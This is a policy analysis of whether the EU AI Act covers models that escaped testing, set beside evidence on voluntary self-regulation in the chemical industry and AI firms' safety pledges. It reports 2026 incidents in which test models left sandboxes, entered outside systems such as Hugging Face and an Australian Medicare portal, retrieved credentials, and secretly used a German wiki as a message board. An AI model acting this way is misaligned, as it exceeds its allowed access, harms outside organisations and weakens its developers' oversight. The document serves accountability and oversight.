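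Bloomberg also dates the questions about the break-ins to October. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent specific questions about the incidents on the previous Friday, 6 November. She said it was still analysing the companies' answers to an earlier, general request. Her account is more reliable on this point and fits the two requests per company reported in KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

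Virkkunen explained the new questions by saying that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office therefore asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A fine for failing to report will not lead a company to report an incident it hasn't noticed, although a duty to monitor its models might.

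The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The proceedings had not opened by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the Commission as still preparing them.

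If the Commission opens proceedings by January, it will have moved about as fast as it did under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms' duties under that law began in August 2023. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and against several other platforms later. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that the platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. Based on that record, OpenAI and Anthropic should expect a long investigation before any fine.

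### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The companies' best defence is that the models were still in testing. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a GPAI model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to testing. He said it was a stretch to claim that an agent that had escaped from a test had been put into service.

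A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Regnier went slightly further, saying that the law can be enforced "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the internal market.

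The comparison with a virus doesn't show that the AI Act covers escapes, though it is a good reason to want a law that does. The Act applies to a model when someone supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market. A model that breaks into a company's servers has affected the market, but nobody has supplied it. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believe that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. They have a reason to stress the gap, since they object to the EU's decision to shelve separate rules on liability for AI. Still, their reading matches that of the companies' lawyers, which is awkward for the Commission given Benifei's role in negotiating the law.

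Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk, gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "that may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of such models. The word "development" would have little purpose if a provider could ignore every risk until release. On this reading, the breach is the provider's failure to assess and reduce the risk of an escape, rather than the escape itself. The people who spoke to Bloomberg similarly described the case as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research.

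Article 55 still applies only to models that the Act covers. Pistillo separates the duties a provider has before it releases a covered model from the question of whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. The strength of the Commission's case therefore depends on what the company did with the model:

- **The model was already on the EU market.** The exclusion in Article 2(8) is for testing before release, so it would not protect the company, and the Commission's case would be strong.
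- **The company released the model in the EU later.** The Commission could then ask whether the company had dealt with the risks of development, as Article 55 requires. The company would reply that Article 2(8) puts the test itself out of reach.
- **The company never released the model.** The Commission would have to rely on the effects of the escape, or show that the company had placed the model on the market by using it internally.

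The AI Office's question about which models were involved could thus settle much of the dispute.

Pistillo finds some support for the idea that internal use can count as placing a model on the market. Under a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, a provider places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which it can do for its own use. It would also be odd if the Act covered weaker systems inside a company but not the most capable models there. But the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo concludes that testing before internal deployment arguably falls outside the Act, so even this argument may not cover an agent that escaped from a test.

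The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which could help the Commission. Anthropic's tests were supposed to take place in a simulation, but a misconfiguration at its testing partner, Irregular, connected the model to the real internet. The Commission could argue that this was in fact a real-world test, whatever Anthropic intended. Anthropic could respond that the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial that someone runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and that it did not set out to run one. Anthropic's reading seems more natural, though a court might be reluctant to let a company benefit from its own mistake.

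### Can the Commission fine conduct from the grace period?

The companies' second defence has drawn less attention. They disclosed these break-ins in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. If a breach during the grace period can never lead to a fine, the companies may escape fines for the incidents that prompted the planned proceedings, even if the Act covers testing.

The point hardly matters for a missing document, because a provider that owed the public a summary in October 2025 and still had not published it in September 2026 was in breach on a day when the Commission could fine it. It matters more for a break-in that began and ended in July, before the Commission could fine anyone for it. The Commission can argue that the duty to manage systemic risk was already law and that the Act postponed only the power to punish a breach. The company can reply that nobody should face a penalty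 that was not available at the time. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars a heavier penalty for a criminal offence than the one that applied when the offence took place, and a company would probably ask the court to extend that principle to large administrative fines. The EU's courts have not yet had a case on this under the AI Act.

The Commission may be able to avoid the question. KultureGeek reports that the Commission wants to know how the two companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents. If a company learned in July that its models could escape and still had no adequate safeguards in September, the failure continued after the Commission gained its powers. The same goes for an incident that a company should have reported but didn't, or for a misleading answer to an AI Office request. The July break-ins would then be evidence of what the company knew, and the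 Commission could base the fine on what the company did afterwards.

### The AI Office's staff and expertise

A case like this needs people who can judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, and the AI Office doesn't have many. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The New Indian Express put the total at about 125 in October. Financial Express reported that the EU had added 38 more people, but Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed those posts and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain called for at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models alone by 2030, and the Office will fall short of that even if it fills all 38 new posts.

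The Office's work is also growing. A recent amendment to the Act gives it sole authority over AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and over those built into very large platforms and search engines. Staff who could help investigate how a model escaped from a test may therefore be busy with cases about chatbots.

The Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts whom the Commission has recruited, including Yoshua Bengio and several researchers who test frontier models professionally. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can issue an alert about a model's systemic risks by simple majority, which allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request measures. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. The experts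 warned that leading developers had inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. Their expertise partly makes up for the shortage of staff, but most have other jobs and cannot run an investigation.

Expertise is also of limited use without access to the model. The New Indian Express reported that the EU took months to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing after the US government issued export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access, but the fine would be much harder to justify if American law prevented the provider from granting access.

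## What other industries show about promises made under threat

Nobody can compare frontier developers that faced the EU's pending fine with similar ones that didn't, but researchers have made comparisons of this kind in older industries. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures in a database, the Toxic Release Inventory. Researchers can therefore check whether plants whose owners made a voluntary promise became cleaner than other plants.

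### Responsible Care, a promise without a penalty

During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The most damaging event was an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but decided by how much, just as AI developers chose their own risk thresholds after Seoul. Members graded their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for poor performance.

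*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, were larger and better known than the others, and also dirtier for their size and sector. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members.

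This result does not prove that the programme made companies worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, and they call the evidence for slower improvement weak. This stricter test relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. The programme was meant to speed up improvement, and King and Lenox are more confident that members did not improve faster.

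The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members cut emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. One possible explanation in the paper is that the programme drew outsiders' attention to companies that had not joined. Membership would then have worked as a kind of insurance, because it made good and bad performers look alike. The study's main weakness is that companies chose whether to join. If members also reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, they would have looked dirtier than they were and had less room to improve.

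Terry Yosie of the trade association, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), replied that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and a mandatory security programme that third parties would verify. From 2005 every member also needed outside certification.

Four later studies tested the programme with and without certification. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) and *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered the years before certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* examined how certification affected emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined how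 it affected accidents.

| Study | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Did membership reduce pollution? | No, members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Did membership reduce accidents? | Yes, by more than two-thirds |
| *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Did certification reduce emissions? | No discernible effect on average |
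| Li and colleagues | 1,136 facilities, 1996–2010 | Did certification reduce accidents? | No significant effect |

The first three studies in the table try to correct for companies choosing to join. They use pressures that push a company towards joining but should not otherwise affect the outcome. The accident study, for example, uses pressure from pollution regulators. Its result holds only if that pressure did not make plants safer in other ways, which is hard to prove. Li and colleagues compare how accidents changed at members' and non-members' plants after certification became mandatory.

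If both of the earlier results are right, the same promise worked for accidents and failed for pollution. A likely reason is that an explosion injures the company's own workers and stops production, while routine pollution mostly harms neighbours. A promise without a penalty may mainly help a company do what already serves its interests.

The certification results give little reason to expect the White House accord's auditors to change much by themselves. Certifiers checked whether a company had a working management system, and a company can run such a system well while setting itself low targets. The Illinois audits of AI developers will have the same weakness. The American Chemistry Council still relies on audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo them and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since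 2017, but it gives no figures for non-members, so readers can't tell whether the programme caused the fall.

### The 33/50 programme: leniency, fear or neither

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 accepted. Resources for the Future's *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* explains that the pledges were not legally enforceable and that companies were free to renege. The EPA also said it would not treat participants more leniently. National releases reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early.

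Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, suspected that companies expected leniency anyway. Their main data cover 319 manufacturing companies with 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. Of the companies that joined, 42% had faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act in the two years before the programme, compared with 10% of the others. Much of that gap arose because the joiners were far larger. After controlling for size and other differences, a recent enforcement action still raised a company's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points.

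Regulators then treated members more leniently. By 1995, joining had reduced a company's inspections by 26% to 37%, depending on the statistical model, and its likelihood of facing an enforcement action by 44%. These estimates account for the companies' lower pollution, so they suggest that regulators rewarded membership itself.

Companies also seem to have joined because they feared new rules. They were more likely to join if they operated in states where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had more members per person, which is consistent with trying to head off stricter regulation. Innes and Sam found no sign that companies joined to attract environmentally minded customers.

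It is much less clear whether the programme reduced emissions. Innes and Sam estimate that it cut the joiners' releases by over 45% of their 1990 level, with 70% to 85% of the effect in the first year. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon estimated a cut of under 19%, and a later one found that the effect disappeared after controlling for changes over time that affected every company. All these estimates depend on separating the programme's effect from whatever made some companies more willing to join. In Innes and Sam's sample, joiners had on average almost seven times as many employees as the other companies.

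Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had all joined. Some of the plants had made their own commitment to the EPA, and the commitment made no difference to emissions. The study shows that a plant's own pledge added little, but it can't rule out an effect of the company's pledge, because the method would miss any improvement a company made at all its plants after joining.

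The disagreement extends to voluntary pollution programmes in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found them effective, others that found them useless, and others that found them counterproductive. The 33/50 programme may have worked by changing how companies managed pollution. *Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs, Environmental Management, and Environmental Performance* (Sam, Khanna and Innes, 2009) found that joining led companies to adopt management systems that treat pollution as a defect to reduce continuously. The programme probably did some good, but it did far less than the fall in national releases suggests.

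### Why inspection and explicit threats can work in opposite directions

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined what makes companies keep promises to police themselves, using data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to find, report and correct their own violations under an EPA policy that offered lower penalties in return. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions.

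This may be because inspections and threats apply pressure at different times. An inspector keeps coming back after a company has made its promise and may notice if nothing has changed. A threat can have most of its effect on the day the company signs. If a regulator writes to a plant manager that the plant must join a self-policing scheme or face penalties, the manager can remove the threat by joining, before doing the costly work of checking the plant. Short and Toffel also stress motivation. Managers who choose to police themselves may see it as their responsibility, while those who do so under threat may see it as a task for the regulator's benefit.

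Another explanation is that threats bring in less willing companies. A plant that volunteers without a threat probably cared about compliance already, and regulators tend to threaten plants they distrust. If so, threats do not weaken commitment, and a threatened plant may still behave better than it would have otherwise. The researchers could not assign inspections and threats at random, so their study can't fully separate the two explanations. They found that facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to keep their promises, which fits the second explanation well.

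Neither explanation is a case against penalties. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement through deterrence. Shimshack and Ward (2007) found that many plants already below their legal pollution limits cut their discharges further when regulators fined *other* plants. A fine on one company can apparently make its neighbours more careful without anyone threatening them. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's account of the research, likewise says that effective programmes discipline members through the threat of government regulation or pressure from non-governmental organisations, and need clear and impartial evaluation.

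These findings make the leniency in the 33/50 programme look risky. The EPA rewarded companies for making a promise by inspecting them less, although inspections seem to be part of what makes companies keep such promises. Most of the estimated cut in emissions came in 1992, and inspections fell only from 1993. This suggests that fewer inspections weakened companies' efforts, though the companies may simply have made the cheapest cuts first. The European Commission faces the same choice, because companies that sign the Code of Practice can expect fewer requests for information. It would be safer to reward them with simpler paperwork and keep checking them as often as other companies.

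### A fixed date: the EU's data protection regulation

Unlike these programmes, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had an enacted penalty with a delayed start. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This was a later start date rather than a grace period, because the new duties began on the same day as the fines. Companies had two years' notice, and the EU did not postpone the start date.

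*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling et al., 2019) tracked 6,579 popular websites across all 28 EU member states from December 2017 to October 2018. By the May deadline, 84.5% of the sites had a privacy policy, and 72.6% of those that already had one updated it close to the date. The share with a notice asking about cookies, the small files that sites use to track visitors, rose by 16 percentage points after January to 62.1%. Progress slowed noticeably after May. Companies responded to the deadline, but many waited until the last few months, as a company would if it wanted to avoid fines at the lowest cost.

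The study's main weakness is that it measured what companies published on their websites, not what they did with people's data. Older privacy laws had also required some of these notices, and the study had no comparison group because all the sites faced the same new law. Companies' own accounts were less encouraging. In a 2018 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the accounting firm EY, fewer than half of the respondents subject to the law said they complied fully.

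Many regulators weren't ready either. Shortly before the deadline, 17 of the 24 data protection authorities that answered a Reuters survey said they lacked the money or the powers to do their new job. The two years gave companies a much stronger reason to rewrite their privacy policies than to rebuild databases that inspectors were unlikely to examine soon.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The studies of emissions under Responsible Care and the 33/50 programme depend on the Toxic Release Inventory, which gave researchers a figure for every large plant, whether or not its owner had made a pledge. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Frontier AI is one of them, because although developers publish test results, there is no common measure of how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, and a company that reports more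 incidents may just be looking harder for them. Without such a measure, an AI company can benefit from a pledge as the chemical companies did, because outsiders can't tell it apart from the other signatories.

The small number of AI companies makes statistics nearly useless, since nobody can estimate an average effect from six signatories. Having so few companies could make self-regulation easier, though. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where Joseph Rees credited an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Nuclear power had few companies, regulation limited the competition between them, and a government regulator stood behind the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI developers are also few, but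 they compete hard, and no agency in the United States has comparable power to shut down a dangerous model. The EU's AI Office comes closer, since it can require a company to withdraw one.

The comparison is also weaker because AI changes faster. The 33/50 programme could use the same 17 chemicals and baseline throughout, and a database built in 2016 was often still in use when the GDPR began to apply. Frontier developers replace their models within months. A safeguard that works on one model may fail on the next, and the models lawmakers had in mind may be out of use by the end of a two-year deferral. Deferral is therefore easier to justify for duties that outlast any one model, such as setting up an incident reporting system, than for tests of a particular model.

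Frontier AI differs from these industries most in the harm it could do. A factory that pollutes too much this year will usually still be there to fine next year, and the fine can reflect the damage. California can fine an AI developer at most $1 million per violation, while its law treats $1 billion in property damage as catastrophic. Lawsuits could add far more, but only up to what the company can pay, and the cost of a disaster won't deter a company that doesn't expect one. Inspection has the advantage that it can happen before the harm. For frontier AI, that means letting outsiders test the safeguards before a company trains a dangerous model or uses one, even inside the company, which is where the break-ins of 2026 began.

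## How AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

AI developers have no common safety measure comparable to the chemical industry's emissions figures, so the share of companies that "comply" depends on what counts as compliance. A company can sign a set of commitments, publish a safety policy, include the commitments in that policy, and then act on it. Far fewer companies have taken the last step than the first, though people often treat all four as the same.

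### The Seoul record

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and each was due to publish a safety policy by February 2025. Four more joined later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which of the twenty have published a policy.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published by March 2025, just after the deadline | United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI (a draft). Canada: Cohere. South Korea: Naver. United Arab Emirates: G42 |
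| Published between March and December 2025 | United States: Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | United States: IBM (a summary of its existing governance). South Korea: Samsung Electronics (a policy for AI on devices) |
| Nothing by December 2025 | United States: Inflection AI. China: 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu. France: Mistral AI. United Arab Emirates: Technology Innovation Institute |

Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published policy in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

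Ten of the original sixteen companies had a policy by March 2025. Three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had published theirs before making the commitment, and the other seven published theirs in the roughly nine months between the commitment and the deadline. This is decent evidence that a precise deadline can get companies to act even without a penalty. But none of the six that missed the deadline had caught up by December. After the Paris summit, a company without a policy had little to gain from publishing one late.

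Some of the published policies also lack elements that the Seoul text describes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recorded which elements each of the twelve published policies contains. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six contain all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and xAI have no condition for halting development, Magic has none for halting a release, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have no capability thresholds. This is a generous test, since METR counted an element as present whether or not it was demanding.

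| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Signed the commitments | 20 companies |
| Published a safety policy by December 2025 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Policy has thresholds and both halting conditions | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Has put most of its policy into practice, by June 2026 | 2 of the 7 signatories in the AI Safety Index |

The two companies in the last row are Anthropic and Meta. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing their policies. Anthropic's rating comes from its own answer to a survey. The institute admits it can't verify what companies tell it, so even this count measures what companies report about their conduct.

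Outsiders can sometimes tell when a company has failed to act on its commitments. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the report, in apparent violation of promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. Google had signed at Seoul and published a policy on time with every element that METR looks for, so any count based only on signatures and published policies would have recorded it as compliant.

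### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, ten months before the Seoul summit, the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using evidence up to the end of 2024. The scores are now out of date because the companies have replaced the models they had then and California has turned some of the same promises into law. The method is still useful for judging later pledges, including the White House accord.

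The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, and the sixteen companies averaged a little over half. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one is possible, because with eleven zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21%.

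Companies scored highest, 92% on average, on watermarking and other ways of showing that AI made an image or a recording. Those that make no audio or image models got full marks by default, which raised the average. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

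A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish any. A company may protect its model weights well but disclose nothing, for good security reasons. Some scores could also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also can't show whether companies acted because of their promises. The researchers suggest that signatories report after six months on what they changed, which would provide some evidence of this.

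### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Four of the nine also appear in the White House study.

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to December 2024 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
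| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |

The other five did worse. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The two columns measure different things, so they do not show a decline between 2024 and 2026. The White House study gave a point for evidence that a practice existed, while for the index, experts judged whether a company's practices were good enough for the risks. A company can publish nearly everything it promised and still be badly prepared. The four companies rank in almost the same order in both, which suggests that companies that disclose more also tend to do more, or at least that experts give credit for disclosure.

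The index can be compared with its December 2025 edition because 35 of the 37 indicators stayed the same. Of the eight companies in both editions, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell and only Meta rose. Some of the fall may come from the two new indicators, which cover harmful incidents and military use. The reviewers also set their own weights for the indicators. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for taking part in the institute's own projects, by answering its survey or endorsing a statement against building superintelligence. Those two can't explain a gap as wide as the one between Anthropic and Mistral, but they make small differences in grades less meaningful.

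### Promises that companies rewrote

The index's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. These are four of the six companies whose policies contained all three elements in METR's comparison. The institute did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

| Company | Earlier policy | Later policy |
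|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that crosses a capability threshold needs the safeguards set for it, and work halts if they are not ready | Version 3.0 (February 2026) turns these duties into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
| OpenAI | The 2023 version allowed release only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower | Version 2 (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
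| Google DeepMind | The 2024 version said the company would put release or development on hold, or take other precautions, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready | The index's reviewers consider this pledge void in effect |

OpenAI's basic test changed less than its wording did. Under both versions, the company could release a dangerous model once it judged that it had reduced the risk enough. The main change in substance is the clause about rivals, though OpenAI promised to publicly announce any adjustment it makes under that clause.

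METR and the index seem to disagree about Google DeepMind. METR found halting conditions in version 3.0 of the company's policy, while the index's reviewers say the company has effectively given up its pause commitment. Both can be right, because a policy may describe when the company would halt without firmly promising to do so. Some of the six policies that passed the test above may therefore not stop a model in practice.

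The companies defend these changes by arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful competitor will take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they support the option of a pause if the other leading companies, including those in China, stop verifiably and at the same time. The new policies are not weaker in every respect. The reviewers still judged Anthropic's policy the most detailed in the industry and credited it with outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

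Critics reply that a promise to stop only matters when a company has something to lose by stopping. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who sat on the panel, said that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That goes further than the policies, which permit such a release under some conditions but include no plan for one. The panel's complaint about incentives is harder to answer, because if every developer will pause only when the others do, none will go first, even if all of them are willing to stop.

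The Seoul stopping rule supports the critics' position because it made no exception for what competitors do. The companies already knew about the competition in May 2024, when their main rivals were signing the same document. Signatories may revise their policies, but publishing a policy that removes the stopping rule is much harder to reconcile with the promise.

Fear of legal liability could be another motive. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments a month after California's law took effect, which fits that motive. But OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, five months before the law was signed, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the index as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a durable replacement. California's replacement is partly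 based on those same voluntary commitments.

### The break-ins of 2026 as a test

The index stopped collecting evidence a few weeks before the public learned that AI models had entered outside systems during tests. These incidents tested companies' promises to keep models under control and to share information when that control fails.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had left a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, OpenAI took about a week after the reported escape to recognize that its own tests were responsible, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

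Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs. It calls the review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but it began the search because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. In August Meta disclosed a similar incident. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) attributes the incident to an error that allowed internet access and reports that it caused no damage.

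OpenAI's own search found the case that has damaged the company most. In June, an internal model looking for figures on medical spending had accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took far too long to tell his government. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the days from the first access on 18 June to OpenAI's email of 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, gives enough detail to divide that delay into stages.

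| | Anthropic's three incidents | OpenAI and the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Model enters the system | From April | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Company identifies the incident | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Company notifies those affected | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of it | 30 July, from Anthropic | 24 September, from Albanese |
| Time from identifying to notifying | 3 days | At least 29 days |

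Measured from the break-in, the two companies were about equally slow, since neither noticed for weeks or months what its models had done. The difference lies in what they did once they knew. OpenAI said that it spent the time between August and 10 September validating the facts and establishing what information the model had reached, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government Website, Albanese Says*. Its review was also far larger, covering billions of runs. That helps to explain why it found the incident late, but much less why it then waited four weeks to send a first warning, which need not have contained a full account. (Anthropic's record has a gap too: by 30 July it had still not managed to reach one of the three organisations.)

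The warning was poor. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, found it a day and a half later. OpenAI said in the email that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But in a later statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It also named three other Australian health and crime statistics bodies whose sites its models had used in unintended ways, though it found no access to individual medical or crime records. OpenAI apologised. The Australian government was also slow, and the Prime Minister's office heard of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

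A separate incident became public only because of the press. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki as a message board, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters had reported it (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six reports, which did not include the Medicare case. OpenAI puts incidents that affect outsiders on what it calls its "Slow Track", for security reasons. Those reasons justify a delay in telling the public, but not in telling the victim.

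The companies had promised little about containment. The Seoul text doesn't require them to keep a model in testing out of other people's computers. OpenAI might have breached its own policy, depending on how it had classified the models and whether the required safeguards were in place before the tests. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had not disclosed either point, or how often its internal models had overstepped their limits in the past year.

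The Seoul signatories' only commitment on reporting was to work towards sharing information. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in the spring that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, so it had set itself no deadline for doing so. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also signed an agreement to warn each other of threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. But Anthropic says it began its search in response to OpenAI's public disclosure, so it was not acting on a private warning. That disclosure, in July, led to at least two large reviews, which is a good argument for everyone to disclose promptly.

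### A pause that no law required

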